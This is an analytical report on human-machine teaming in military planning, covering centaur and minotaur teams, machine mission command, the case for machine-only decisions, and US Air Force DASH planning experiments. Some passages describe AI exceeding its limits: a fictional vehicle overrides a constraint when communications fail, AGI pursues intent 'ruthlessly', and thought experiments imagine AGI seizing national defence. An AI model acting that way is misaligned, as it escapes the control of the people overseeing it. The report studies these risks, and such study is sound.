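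In the blockade, the staff would enter the government's aim and its limits, such as a minimum distance from the rival's coast. The software would generate detailed versions of the convoy, counter-blockade and negotiation concepts, each with an estimated chance of success and a measure of uncertainty. Officers would discard the unworkable plans and change the others by talking to the system, sketching on a map, or marking part of a plan as bad. After each change, the software would report the new risks and benefits. Once the admiral had chosen a plan, the software would keep preparing branches, or contingency options, for events such as the loss of a port.

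This design is fast and searches widely, but the machine frames the problem before the person chooses. The software that scored concepts by tonnage, and so dropped negotiation, worked this way. McDowell and colleagues would let staff change the selection criteria, so an officer could bring negotiation back by giving more weight to avoiding escalation, but only if someone first noticed that it was missing.

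Layton, writing for RUSI, suspects that machine proposals could favour positional over manoeuvre warfare. Positional warfare wears down troops and equipment, which software can count, while manoeuvre warfare tries to cause panic and paralysis in the enemy's command, and panic is hard to quantify. Layton suggests that Ukraine's growing use of Delta, a system that combines battlefield information, might have contributed to the shift towards positional fighting in 2023, but concedes that nobody could prove it. Minefields and drones are enough to explain much of that shift. The mechanism is still plausible, and a navy could test for it by checking whether its planning software ranks attrition above surprise across many exercises.

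Planning also trains the staff who do it. McDowell and colleagues point out that staff procedures repeat and restate ideas and have officers discuss them as a group, which helps officers under stress understand the plan and one another. Replacing these procedures with a finished plan could save hours but leave the staff less able to adapt when the plan fails. The researchers illustrate their vision with a fictional staff sergeant whose career moves from checking data to analysing intelligence, firepower and supply, and only then to adjusting plans. Such a career would give people some of the practice Bainbridge feared they would lose.

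### When a person proposes and the machine criticises

The admiral's staff could instead write their concepts before seeing any machine output. Software would then search the concepts for weaknesses, perhaps by playing the rival and looking for the way to defeat each one with the fewest resources. It might report that the convoy plan works only if neutral shipowners keep sailing after the first loss, or that the rival could stop the convoys by mining one harbour. The staff would have to answer each criticism or change the plan, and the admiral would choose after reading the concepts and the criticisms.

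A critic of this kind could help with the human failings that trouble defenders of human-only strategy. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox, US Army War College faculty members writing for the Modern War Institute, cite Marc Bloch, a historian who served on a French army staff in 1940. Bloch blamed the French defeat partly on commanders' rigid thinking and lack of imagination. Software could challenge such thinking without the career risk a junior officer might face.

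Staff who write the first draft also keep practising the skill, and the machine has less influence over how they frame the problem. But this design takes longer, and a critic limited to the submitted plans may never raise an option that the staff overlooked. For a decision that takes days, officers can combine the two designs by drafting their concepts alone, then seeing the machine's criticisms and its own proposals together. They would then see where the machine's list differs from theirs, and could notice if negotiation had disappeared.

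### Minotaurs

Machines could also direct the work while people carry it out. In the blockade, software would assign each escort a station, tell the engine room what speed to hold and the crew which launcher to reload. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, call this kind of team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body. They expect minotaurs to be more common than centaurs in key areas of future war.

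Their main reason is that engineers have found it easier to automate thinking than physical work. Software can plan and calculate, but robots still struggle to move through clutter and handle unfamiliar objects. Civilian employers have organised work accordingly. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms decide where to store goods and what to ship, and people fetch items they could not find without the machine's instructions. Logistics software sets lorry drivers' routes, sensors record their speed, and some systems penalise them automatically.

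Sparrow and Henschke think military planners have missed this because the best-known unmanned systems fly, and the air contains few obstacles. On land, soldiers have to cross mud, clear buildings and set up defences. At sea, sailors load weapons and service engines, but software could plausibly choose routes, control air defences and rank targets. There is also an ethical argument that commanders may have a duty to use machine command if it reacts faster, prevents friendly fire and saves soldiers' lives.

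Scharre's case for centaurs depends on people handling surprise, context and moral judgment. Sparrow and Henschke reply that circumstances sometimes make the judgment easy. In some engagements every enemy submarine may be a lawful target, so the machine only has to distinguish submarines from civilian vessels. Their reply answers the objection for some tactical uses, but not for a blockade that the government wants to keep limited, where sinking a lawful target could still ruin the policy.

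People may also dislike taking orders from software. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Lushenko and Sparrow that found US military cadets were more willing to deploy in centaur teams, which humans lead, than in minotaur teams, which machines lead. This doesn't show that centaur teams perform better, and the cadets might change their minds if minotaur units suffered fewer casualties.

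Calling a minotaur a team can hide how little its human members decide. If a gunner has no real chance to refuse when the software orders a shot, the decision is machine-only, even though a person loads the weapon and pulls the trigger.

The three designs divide the functions of the blockade in different ways.

| | Machine proposes, person chooses | Person proposes, machine criticises | Machine directs, people carry out |
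|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose-setting** | Software estimates the cost of each possible aim, and ministers choose | Ministers draft the aim, and software looks for conflicts, such as a loss limit too low to achieve it | Ministers set the aim beforehand, and software applies it |
| **Concept generation** | Software drafts the concepts, and the admiral picks or amends one | Staff draft the concepts, software attacks them, and the admiral chooses | Software selects convoys and assigns the ships |
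| **Tactical employment** | Software recommends firing on the drone, and the captain approves or refuses | The captain prepares to fire, and software warns that the contact may be civilian | Software orders the crew to fire, and they comply |

A critic is most useful when there is time to respond to its warnings, so it suits the upper rows. The minotaur's speed advantage matters most in the bottom row, where a critic's warning may come too late.

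### The strategic centaur

Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox propose different teams for different levels of war. They expect tactical and operational teams to drift towards the minotaur model, because speed gives an advantage and people slow things down, and they accept that this may be appropriate. At the strategic level, they want commanders to resist the drift. A "strategic centaur" would be a senior leader who uses machine analysis to see patterns and forecast effects but still makes the judgments. They call for changes to planning methods and senior officers' education so that leaders learn to recognise when their systems have detected something others have missed.

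Part of the evidence for human-machine teaming comes from chess. Human-machine teams once played better than either partner alone, but when players have only thirty to sixty seconds for a move, the human adds nothing. This supports giving fast decisions to machines, but it does not show that people add value to slow ones. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed winner, while human strategists are supposed to add value on questions that have neither.

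The three authors expect readers to see the strategic centaur, which pairs a machine with human judgment, as another promise of victory through technology. In the 1990s many American officers believed that a small number of sophisticated weapons could achieve strategic effects without massed forces. This approach, called effects-based operations, was formally dropped from US doctrine in 2007. The authors reply that human judgment would restrain overconfidence in the machine. It might, but leaders can also become overconfident in the combination.

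Their proposal is also in tension with itself. They urge strategic leaders to think faster than their adversaries and warn that a side that falls behind may never catch up. They expect the same pressure for speed to turn tactical centaurs into minotaurs. If minotaurs also run the operational level, machines will generate many of the campaign concepts. The choice between convoys and a counter-blockade could be made at that level, and it would greatly affect whether the war widens. Dividing authority by function would avoid this, because the admiral would choose the concept at whatever level the choice arose.

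### Giving a machine its mission

A commander who uses a machine as a subordinate has to decide how much freedom to give it. Hepworth and colleagues think the debate about autonomous weapons has relied too much on "meaningful human control", which they understand as direct supervision with the ability to intervene. An enemy can jam the communications that supervision requires, and constant checking slows the machine down. They instead propose "meaningful human command", in which a person sets the intent and limits and the machine chooses its own actions within them, as a human subordinate does under mission command.

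Hepworth and colleagues break mission command into six principles and compare their view of machines with an earlier assessment by Bunker in 2020.

| Principle | What it asks of a subordinate | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Can a machine meet it? Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual trust** | To trust the commander and earn trust in return | No | No |
| **Shared understanding** | To see the problem, purpose and risks as the commander does | Partly | Yes, as a working model of the mission |
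| **Commander's intent** | To act towards the purpose and end state | Partly | Yes |
| **Mission orders** | To achieve a result without instructions on method | Partly | Yes |
| **Disciplined initiative** | To solve unexpected problems without departing from the intent | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| **Risk acceptance** | To act decisively while managing known risks | Yes | Yes |

They support the more favourable verdicts with a fictional story. A soldier needs urgent surgery, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander tells an unmanned ground vehicle to take the soldier to hospital, and it offers three routes that trade speed against concealment. The commander chooses the middle one, gives concealment priority, and requires the vehicle to report any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle too visible, it slows down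 without consulting the commander, because the delay is only 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to consult the commander but has no signal, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the change when the message arrives.

The story explains the idea well, but it is fiction and so is not evidence that a real machine would behave this way. When communications failed, the vehicle decided on its own to exceed a limit. If losing communications releases a machine from some of its constraints, an enemy could use jamming to push it into riskier behaviour. A navy would need to specify which limits the machine may relax when it is alone and which always hold.

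Some of the verdicts depend on generous definitions. A machine can calculate a risk, but it has no life or career to lose, so the commander who sent it still has to accept the risk. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only through questionnaires about how well people understand the machine. There is no agreed way to measure how well the machine understands the mission. Human subordinates also rely on knowledge that the order leaves unstated. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Boyd thought the secret of the German form of mission command lay in what commanders and subordinates did not have to tell each other. A machine lacks the years of shared service that help human subordinates fill those gaps.

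In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, an essay that predates *I, Warbot*, Payne raises a deeper difficulty. He argues that people often discover what they want only as events unfold, so a statement of intent written beforehand may not cover what a fast machine encounters. Ministers might sincerely accept the loss of two frigates, then find after the first sinking that they would rather negotiate. A human captain who heard the news could guess that ministers had changed their minds and hold back. An autonomous escort would keep applying the original limit until somebody changed it. Payne notes that a person can intervene to update the guidance, but that this slows the response.

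Mission command therefore transfers best to missions with a clear result and measurable limits, such as delivering a casualty or holding position in a convoy. It transfers less well to choosing a concept, because each concept may reveal an aspect of the purpose that ministers had not considered.

### Who decided?

The main objection to teaming is that shared work makes it hard to say who decided. Suppose the admiral approves a convoy plan that software drafted, staff adjusted and a contractor's scoring rule ranked first. If the plan leads to a wider war, each party can blame another. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect the problem to grow as software becomes more autonomous, because once it chooses and carries out actions within an approved mission, responsibility spreads among the people who designed, authorised and deployed it.

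Conversely, one person who had little control can get all the blame. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by researchers at the Dutch institute TNO, warns that a person handed a decision without the time or information to make it becomes a scapegoat for bad design.

Supporters of teaming reply that designers can assign authority by stage. Military decisions involved many people long before AI, and the TNO researchers cite an analysis that identifies 24 stages between a political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack. In their view, a team must have meaningful human control across all those stages, rather than depend on a single button for it. In their scheme, people make every decision that affects human values, though machines may carry those decisions out.

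People can exercise this control in advance, when they have more time to think, or at the moment of action, when they know more about the situation. The researchers recommend deciding as much as possible beforehand while leaving room for late corrections. Before a surveillance mission, for example, a drone's operators might forbid it to fly low over civilians, or they might take over during the mission when civilians appear. Eight soldiers tried working with robots in a virtual-reality search-and-rescue mission. Some of them valued control but did not want to approve large numbers of robot actions. This early design trial was too small to prove much, but it suggests that machines that ask for approval at every step would soon annoy their supervisors.

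In the blockade, ministers could set the aim and the acceptable losses. The admiral would approve the criteria for ranking concepts and then choose a concept, and the captain would decide, within the rules of engagement, whether to fire. Annett and Giordano would also require human checkpoints wherever a decision might escalate the conflict, and logs that investigators could audit. They think danger increases when human involvement weakens, so a highly automated system with active checks could be safer than a simpler one that people watch passively.

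Assigning authority by stage, rather than vaguely promising teamwork, gives an investigator someone to question about each stage. It works less well when one stage decides the next without anyone noticing, as when the tonnage criterion ruled out negotiation. The log would record the admiral's approval of the convoy plan, but it would show that negotiation had been ruled out only if the designers had made the software record the options it discarded.

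## The case for letting machines decide

Advocates of machine-only decision-making argue that a capable enemy will not allow the time that audits, checkpoints and approvals take. Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, made the fullest version of this argument in August 2026. It concerns a war between two forces that both have what Lacey calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every cognitive task. Commanders would state their intent beforehand, in a document that might run to tens of thousands of pages, and give the machines no further orders.

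Lacey expects AGI by 2035 at the latest. Even if it never arrives, Lacey thinks planners should expect much the same war, because recorded exercises and thousands of simulations give the US military enough data to train a narrower AI that fights as well as AGI would. It is doubtful that this data is enough, because the machines in Lacey's war also have to move forces between regions after a plan fails, and there are few real examples of that to learn from.

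### Speed

An opponent whose machines act without waiting for human approval will act first. In the opening seconds of the war Lacey describes, software agents defend friendly networks, search for weaknesses in enemy networks and reroute data around damage. If a commander paused these agents to understand what was happening, the enemy's machines would remain free to act. Lacey therefore rejects human supervision as well as human approval.

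Delay can also make decisions worse. US Army War College professors Hill and Gerras argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (War Room, the college's journal, 2024) that small human delays compound in a network of autonomous sensors and weapons. Each late decision relies on older information, and the next decision builds on the late one.

Keith Dear, a Royal Air Force intelligence officer, drew an analogy from finance in *The Science of Information Warfare* (2019), a set of slides for a defence trade show. He noted that financial firms in London and New York trade in under 400 microseconds, and that a one-millisecond delay costs more than $100 million a year. On one slide, he concluded that human-machine teaming is "only a short-term answer".

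A financial trade consists entirely of information, so only a signal has to travel. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to reach a target 75 kilometres away, and a two-minute approval before launch lengthens the attack by less than 7 per cent. Microseconds matter in attacks on networks, in jamming and in the last moments of missile defence. In most other fighting, the pace depends on how fast ships and aircraft can move. Even there, approvals can add up, and a plan that needs twenty in sequence, at two minutes each, takes forty minutes longer.

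### Scale

Even patient reviewers can face more recommendations than they can read. Hill and Gerras compare them to the workers in the television comedy *I Love Lucy* who hide chocolates in their clothes and mouths because the conveyor belt moves too fast for them to wrap every one. They predict that overloaded officers will approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the machine without checking, or change its settings without permission, for example by extending a deadline or letting the software handle more cases by itself. Machines would then be making the decisions, although the force would still claim to have a human in the loop.

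Approval quickly loses its value when strikes are bundled. Suppose software proposes 50 strikes, each with a 5 per cent chance of being a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 92 per cent chance that the package contains at least one. An officer who can only accept or reject the whole package must either approve a probable mistake or reject about 47 sound strikes.

In one American trial, a single person could control 110 drones 97 per cent of the time, and China soon announced a figure of 200. Lacey thinks both countries are planning too small and expects far larger numbers, imagining thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones. If a swarm of 10,000 had ten targets and lost 1,000 drones on the first, a tactical agent would reassign some of the rest. If the enemy destroyed the whole swarm, a higher-level agent would send replacements from elsewhere.

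The scale argument is weaker when the attacker controls the pace. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who said that an AI system used in Gaza always had another 36,000 targets waiting. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 3,000 hours, or 60 hours for each of 50 officers. A force on the offensive can assign more reviewers or strike fewer targets, but a ship facing thirty incoming missiles has neither option.

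### Quality

Commanders have limited attention, carry preconceptions and need sleep, as The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, points out. Machines do not panic or tire, and Lacey adds that they do not suddenly lose confidence. They can also hold far more in memory than people can. In *A Very British AI Revolution in Intelligence is Needed*, a 2018 article in War on the Rocks, Dear recalls taking weeks in Basra in 2005 to realise that two insurgents with the same name were different people, which software could have worked out quickly from existing reports.

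In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making*, a 2019 RUSI Journal article, Dear expects machines to outperform people in so many fields that people will be forced to take themselves out of the loop. Some of the machines' advice will be correct but hard to explain, and people who don't understand it may reject it. In chess, according to an earlier article by Dear, a human and a computer together now play worse than the computer alone.

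This argument also has a moral version. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) applies the philosophical idea of "dirty hands" to commanders who refuse AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. Under this idea, a leader who does wrong to prevent a greater evil is still responsible for the wrong. Hill and Gerras suggest that a machine designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person advised by a machine. They cite research in which decision-makers judged job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. Hiring is very different from targeting, but the result suggests that a machine's recommendation may change how its user sees the people affected.

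Human weakness alone does not justify removing people from decisions. The Cove treats human weakness as a reason to pair a commander with AI, and Filler wants responsibility to stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. To justify machine-only decisions, one must also show that people add more errors than they remove, which could be true for chess moves but not for campaign plans.

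A machine's steadiness can also be a disadvantage. Soldiers who lose confidence retreat or surrender, which ends many battles before one side is destroyed. Machines without fear could keep fighting, and Lacey accepts that both sides might run out of drones and missiles before either wins.

### Competitive pressure

A government that dislikes machine-only decisions might still adopt them because it expects its rival to. Zweibelson argues that competitors will surely design whatever AI system a country declines to build, and that national self-interest will override ethical and legal concerns in a perpetual arms race. In War on the Rocks, Dear urged Britain to commit to automating 60 per cent of its intelligence collection, processing and analysis by 2025, partly because the country might never regain an advantage lost to faster adversaries.

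Whether a side can resist this pressure depends on what it gains by delegating alone. Suppose two navies each score 3 if both keep human approval, and 1 if both delegate and suffer more accidents. A navy that keeps approval while its rival delegates scores 0. If the lone delegator scores 4, delegating is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both navies delegate and end up with 1. If the lone delegator's machines make enough mistakes to cut its score to 2, each navy prefers to keep approval as long as it expects the other to do so.

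In the second case, inspections or other evidence of restraint could sustain the arrangement, while in the first only enforceable limits would. Lacey writes as though the first case is certain. But the difference between 4 and 2 depends on how much speed is worth and how often the machines fail, so competitive pressure cannot justify delegation if the arguments about speed and quality are wrong.

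### The Chinese debate

American writers often cite China as the rival that will delegate first. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, anticipated a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. People would keep ultimate authority but take no part in individual combat decisions. Much of this interest came from the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Influential PLA strategists took the match as evidence that AI could do planning comparable to that needed in war.

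The wider Chinese discussion is more cautious. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) surveyed 52 articles from Chinese official media between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of their writers expected people to stay in command, above all at the strategic level, where they would decide when to start fighting, what plans to follow and when to disengage. Many drew on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. Others argued that war is ultimately about influencing a human enemy, or that machines lack the flexibility to outwit one.

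A minority expected the roles to reverse, with people supporting machine decision-making. One of them, also citing AlphaGo, predicted that neural networks' strategic abilities would take people out of the loop. One opponent accepted that autonomous systems might not need human control but insisted that only people could decide when and how to use them, and called total autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race".

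These articles are weak evidence of what China will do. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the articles may reflect neither official policy nor the technology that the PLA is building. Kania thought that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take people out of the loop, but also noted that its leaders centralise authority and hesitate to delegate even to junior officers. That distrust could make them prefer machines to subordinates, or fear losing control to either. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) reports that the PLA's own newspaper, PLA Daily, has since warned that autonomous decision-making may struggle in changing combat where human intuition matters.

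### What the advocates leave to people

None of these writers proposes letting a machine choose the purpose of a war. The table lists their arguments separately from what they would leave to humans.

| | Main arguments | What people keep | Their own cautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lacey** | Speed, scale and competition | The decision to start a war, and the commander's intent | AGI may fail outside its training data, and will apply only the moral limits written into its orders |
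| **Zweibelson** | Speed and competition | No fixed share, because this is a forecast and a warning | Societies build new weapons without considering where they lead |
| **Dear** | Speed, scale, quality and competition | Expert guidance of the algorithms, at least for now | Correct advice may be hard to explain |
| **Chinese minority view** | Speed and complexity | In some versions, a place in the chain of command | Other Chinese writers warn of corrupted data and inflexible systems |

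Zweibelson comes closest to describing machines that set purposes. *The Singleton Paradox* concerns a future AI that takes over central decision-making for whole societies and might end war or start a catastrophic one. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, also from Marine Corps University, describes a fictional case in which American leaders give an AGI control of national defence because it claims that nothing else can stop China's. Within 12 hours China's AGI responds, and the two systems destroy the technology that civilisation depends on. Both are thought experiments about danger, and Zweibelson does not expect changes on this scale in the next decade or two.

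Lacey nominally has humans set the purpose, but in practice lets machines decide some of it. If losses in the Taiwan Strait became very heavy, Lacey's operational agents could abandon operations there and look for better opportunities. That would be a decision about purpose, although Lacey would reply that the commander's intent already covers such cases. It can cover them only if ministers know beforehand how they will feel about each loss, and Payne argued that people often do not.

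### Machine-only decisions already in service

Automated air defences already make machine-only decisions, and Kania lists ship-borne ballistic missile defence as another highly automated system. The simplest case is automatic close-in defence, a ship's last protection against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the final three kilometres in ten seconds. In that time a person would have to notice the alarm, identify the object and give the order to fire, and the guns would have to hit it.

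Other conditions besides shortage of time make this acceptable. The crew chooses when to switch the system on and can switch it off when friendly aircraft are near. Speed, height and direction distinguish an incoming missile from most other things over the sea, so the criteria can be narrow. The defence acts only against approaching objects within a few kilometres. A navy can test it against many practice targets before relying on it. Designers can also leave doubtful cases to an operator, as in Zweibelson's rocket-defence example.

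Lacey extends this principle from ships to whole armed forces, arguing that they should be ready to defend themselves without authorisation once an enemy attacks. Most of the conditions are not met at that scale. A response across a country's networks, satellites and missile forces is not confined to a small defended area, and no exercise can test all of it. The response also depends on correctly establishing that an attack has begun. Lacey cites the history of false nuclear alerts as a reason why humans should keep the decision to start a war, but a machine that wrongly concluded that an enemy had attacked would, in effect, be making that decision.

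### When review is worth the delay

A small model shows how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A machine makes recommendations, a share *e* of which are errors that would each cost *L*. A human reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, so review saves *e·c·L* per recommendation on average. It also has two costs. One is the cost of delay, *D*. The other arises because the reviewer wrongly rejects a share *f* of the good recommendations, each of which would have brought a gain *G*. Good recommendations make up 1 − *e* of the total, so review pays when:

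*e·c·L* > *D* + (1 − *e*)·*f·G*

Suppose that 5 per cent of a machine's recommendations are errors, and that a human reviewer catches 40 per cent of these but also rejects 2 per cent of the good recommendations. If each error does 100 units of harm and each good recommendation brings 20 units of benefit, review prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2 units of harm per recommendation and loses 0.95 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.38 units of benefit. Review is therefore worthwhile if the delay it causes does less than 1.62 units of harm per recommendation. Experiments are needed to find out how often real reviewers catch errors.

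| Loss from one error (*L*) | Review pays if delay costs less than |
|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing: review loses even without delay |
| 100 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 19.62 |
| 10,000 | 199.62 |

Speed is a weaker reason to automate a decision when the stakes are higher, because catching an error prevents more harm, while a given delay may do no more harm than it would otherwise. In the blockade, choosing wrongly between convoys and a counter-blockade could widen the war, but another day of review might mean losing only a day's supplies. A force should therefore be most reluctant to automate high-stakes decisions that leave time for review.

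Close-in defence is different because delay is dangerous. If waiting means losing the ship, and the ship is valued at 500, review is worthwhile only when an error would do more than about 25,000 worth of harm, fifty times the value of the ship. Firing at a flock of birds would do far less harm than that, but firing at an airliner might not, which is a reason to exclude aircraft from the criteria for automatic fire.

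If a better machine makes errors in only 0.5 per cent of cases, review is no longer worthwhile when the loss from an error is 100. When that loss is 1,000, review is still worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than about 1.60. Making a machine ten times more reliable would therefore do little to strengthen the case for letting it act without review if commanders also used it for decisions with ten times the stakes. Review is less attractive when the machine's advice is correct but hard to explain. If puzzled reviewers reject 20 per cent of good recommendations instead of 2 per cent, review does more harm than good when the loss from an error is 100, even without any delay. When that loss is 1,000, review is still worthwhile as long as the loss from delay is below 16.2.

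The model leaves out a good deal. A hurried reviewer catches fewer errors, so *c* and *D* are not independent. Someone must also put a value on a ship, an airliner and a wider war in the same units, which takes the kind of judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay thought prediction made more valuable.

### Wrong goals, repeated errors and deception

A machine can carry out its orders exactly and still do something its commander never wanted. Lacey acknowledges that AGI would pursue the commander's intent ruthlessly, whereas earlier war plans could leave moral limits unstated because commanders trusted human officers to supply them. If the intent in the blockade made reopening sea access quickly the top priority, the machines might bomb the rival's harbours. If staff added a limit on ships sunk, the machines could obey it and cut off the rival capital's electricity instead.

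Lacey answers that teams of officers and AI systems would prepare by testing the intent in thousands of simulations, updating it constantly, and teaching the machines what not to do. Testing would find many gaps, but a simulation that measured escalation only by ships sunk would also fail to count the attack on the power grid as escalation. The document's length is another problem. At two minutes a page, a minister would need about 670 hours to read 20,000 pages. In practice, ministers would approve a summary, and the officers and software that wrote the rest would settle many questions about what the war was worth.

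Delegation can also repeat one error across a whole force. If 1,000 drones each make one decision with an independent 5 per cent chance of error, about 50 will make an error. If they all share a program with a hidden flaw, there could instead be a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 err together. The average number of errors is 50 in both cases, but a commander can recover much more easily from 50 errors than from 1,000.

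Advocates can reply that a shared flaw is easier to correct, because one software update fixes every drone, while a navy has to retrain its crews one by one. People could also check a sample of decisions instead of approving every one. If a reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of spotting the flaw in any one decision, ten independent checks would have a 99.4 per cent chance of finding it. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a reviewer who misses the flaw once may miss it every time. A swarm could also finish its attack before the tenth check, so sampling is better suited to a long campaign.

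Hill and Gerras warn that improvising officers will destabilise automated forces. They draw on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small errors can spread quickly through complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. But removing the officers would leave the machines just as dependent on one another, with fewer pauses in which anyone might notice an error spreading.

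Enemies will also cause errors deliberately. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that corrupted data, misleading inputs and electronic warfare can turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into a weakness. Chinese writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey make a similar point. One cites an attack on a Russian air base in Syria, where the defenders used electronic warfare to take control of 6 of the 13 attacking drones.

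People fall for deception too, and a machine might learn from it faster. Lacey imagines drones built only to be shot down while reporting what hit them, and software that rewrites itself before the next phase. But such software learns from what the enemy lets it see. A defender could leave its best radars off during the first attack, make one route look safe, and wait there for the second attack.

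A low error rate in peacetime trials is therefore a poor guide to how much review a force will need in war. If enemy decoys raised the model's error rate from 5 to 50 per cent, and an error still cost 100, review would be worthwhile up to a delay cost of 19.8 instead of 1.62. Even if the decoys also fooled most reviewers, so that review caught only a tenth of the errors, it would be worthwhile up to a delay cost of 4.8.

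## Can machines produce sound military plans?

How much review a machine's plans need depends on their quality. Advocates of machine-only decisions expect software to plan better than a human staff, while defenders of human strategy doubt that it can plan well for unprecedented situations. Recent experiments can settle part of this dispute. In some of them, software matched or beat people at assigning aircraft and weapons to tasks. The experiments did not cover choices such as whether to use convoys or a counter-blockade, where it is much harder to agree on a good answer.

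### The DASH experiments of 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three short experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies and a team of military programmers wrote planning tools for them. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, tried the tools in simulated missions. The Air Force divides command and control (C2) into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each experiment dealt with one of them.

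DASH 2, in July, covered "match effectors", which means finding the best available weapon for an identified target. This can be slow because one strike may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link to connect them. The developers first watched the crews work without software, then built their tools and adjusted them over repeated 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the crews. When an order arrived, the software displayed a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, and a battle manager chose from it.

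The US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, published the initial results in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. It reported that machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than human-only teams and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

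In DASH 3, held in September, American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce complete courses of action (COAs) for problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. The Air Force published the results in January 2026. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools generated plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

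### What the DASH figures measure

The size of the speed advantage depends on how it is measured. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, said that the machines in DASH 2 made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software was 400 times faster per plan. A commander waiting for the first set of options would get it about 120 times faster, not counting the time needed to check the plans.

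Checking machine-generated plans could take much longer than producing them. More than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were about 70 per cent valid, though Ohlund said a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 90 of the 300 would be faulty, and an officer who spent a minute on each of the 300 would need five hours. In practice the officer would read only the top few, so the quality of the ranking would matter more than the number of options.

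Claude also said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives one of his examples, in which software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. His criticism is compatible with the finding that people made about as many mistakes. But a reviewer will catch an absurd plan more easily than one that looks sensible but uses the wrong sensor.

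DASH 3 did not show that the developers had solved this problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the best tool would handle clouds.

That figure also comes from the best of seven teams' tools, and picking the best tool after the results are in makes the machines look better than they are. If every tool produced valid plans 85 per cent of the time and the Air Force graded 30 plans from each, the best tool would score about 93 per cent on average by luck alone. Henley does not say how many plans the Air Force graded, but such luck could explain only a small part of a gap of 49 percentage points.

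There is more reason to be cautious about the human score. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said that the organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training, given them an hour and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified approximations of the data they normally worked with. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company with the best tool had standardised the data and rewritten the text for the tool to use.

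The 48 per cent figure therefore describes crews doing unfamiliar work under pressure, and a practised planning staff might do much better. But war also forces people to solve unfamiliar problems under pressure, so the comparison still matters. Software may help most when a crew has to use forces it knows little about. In DASH 2, a staff sergeant first thought of using a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate a target, then realised that a satellite might do it without putting the aircraft at risk.

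Ohlund cautioned that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in developing an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, the process would take just over four hours, and cutting one step to one minute would save about 7 per cent of that time. A large saving would require software to speed up most of the other steps too.

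### Chaining the tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH that used three AI tools in sequence. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the weapons, and the third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia said the crew could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that initial trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

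Using tools in sequence can speed up planning, but it can also compound errors. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, about 91 per cent of the final plans will be free of error. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 73 per cent. A later tool might catch an earlier one's mistake, but it might also build a careful plan around the wrong target.

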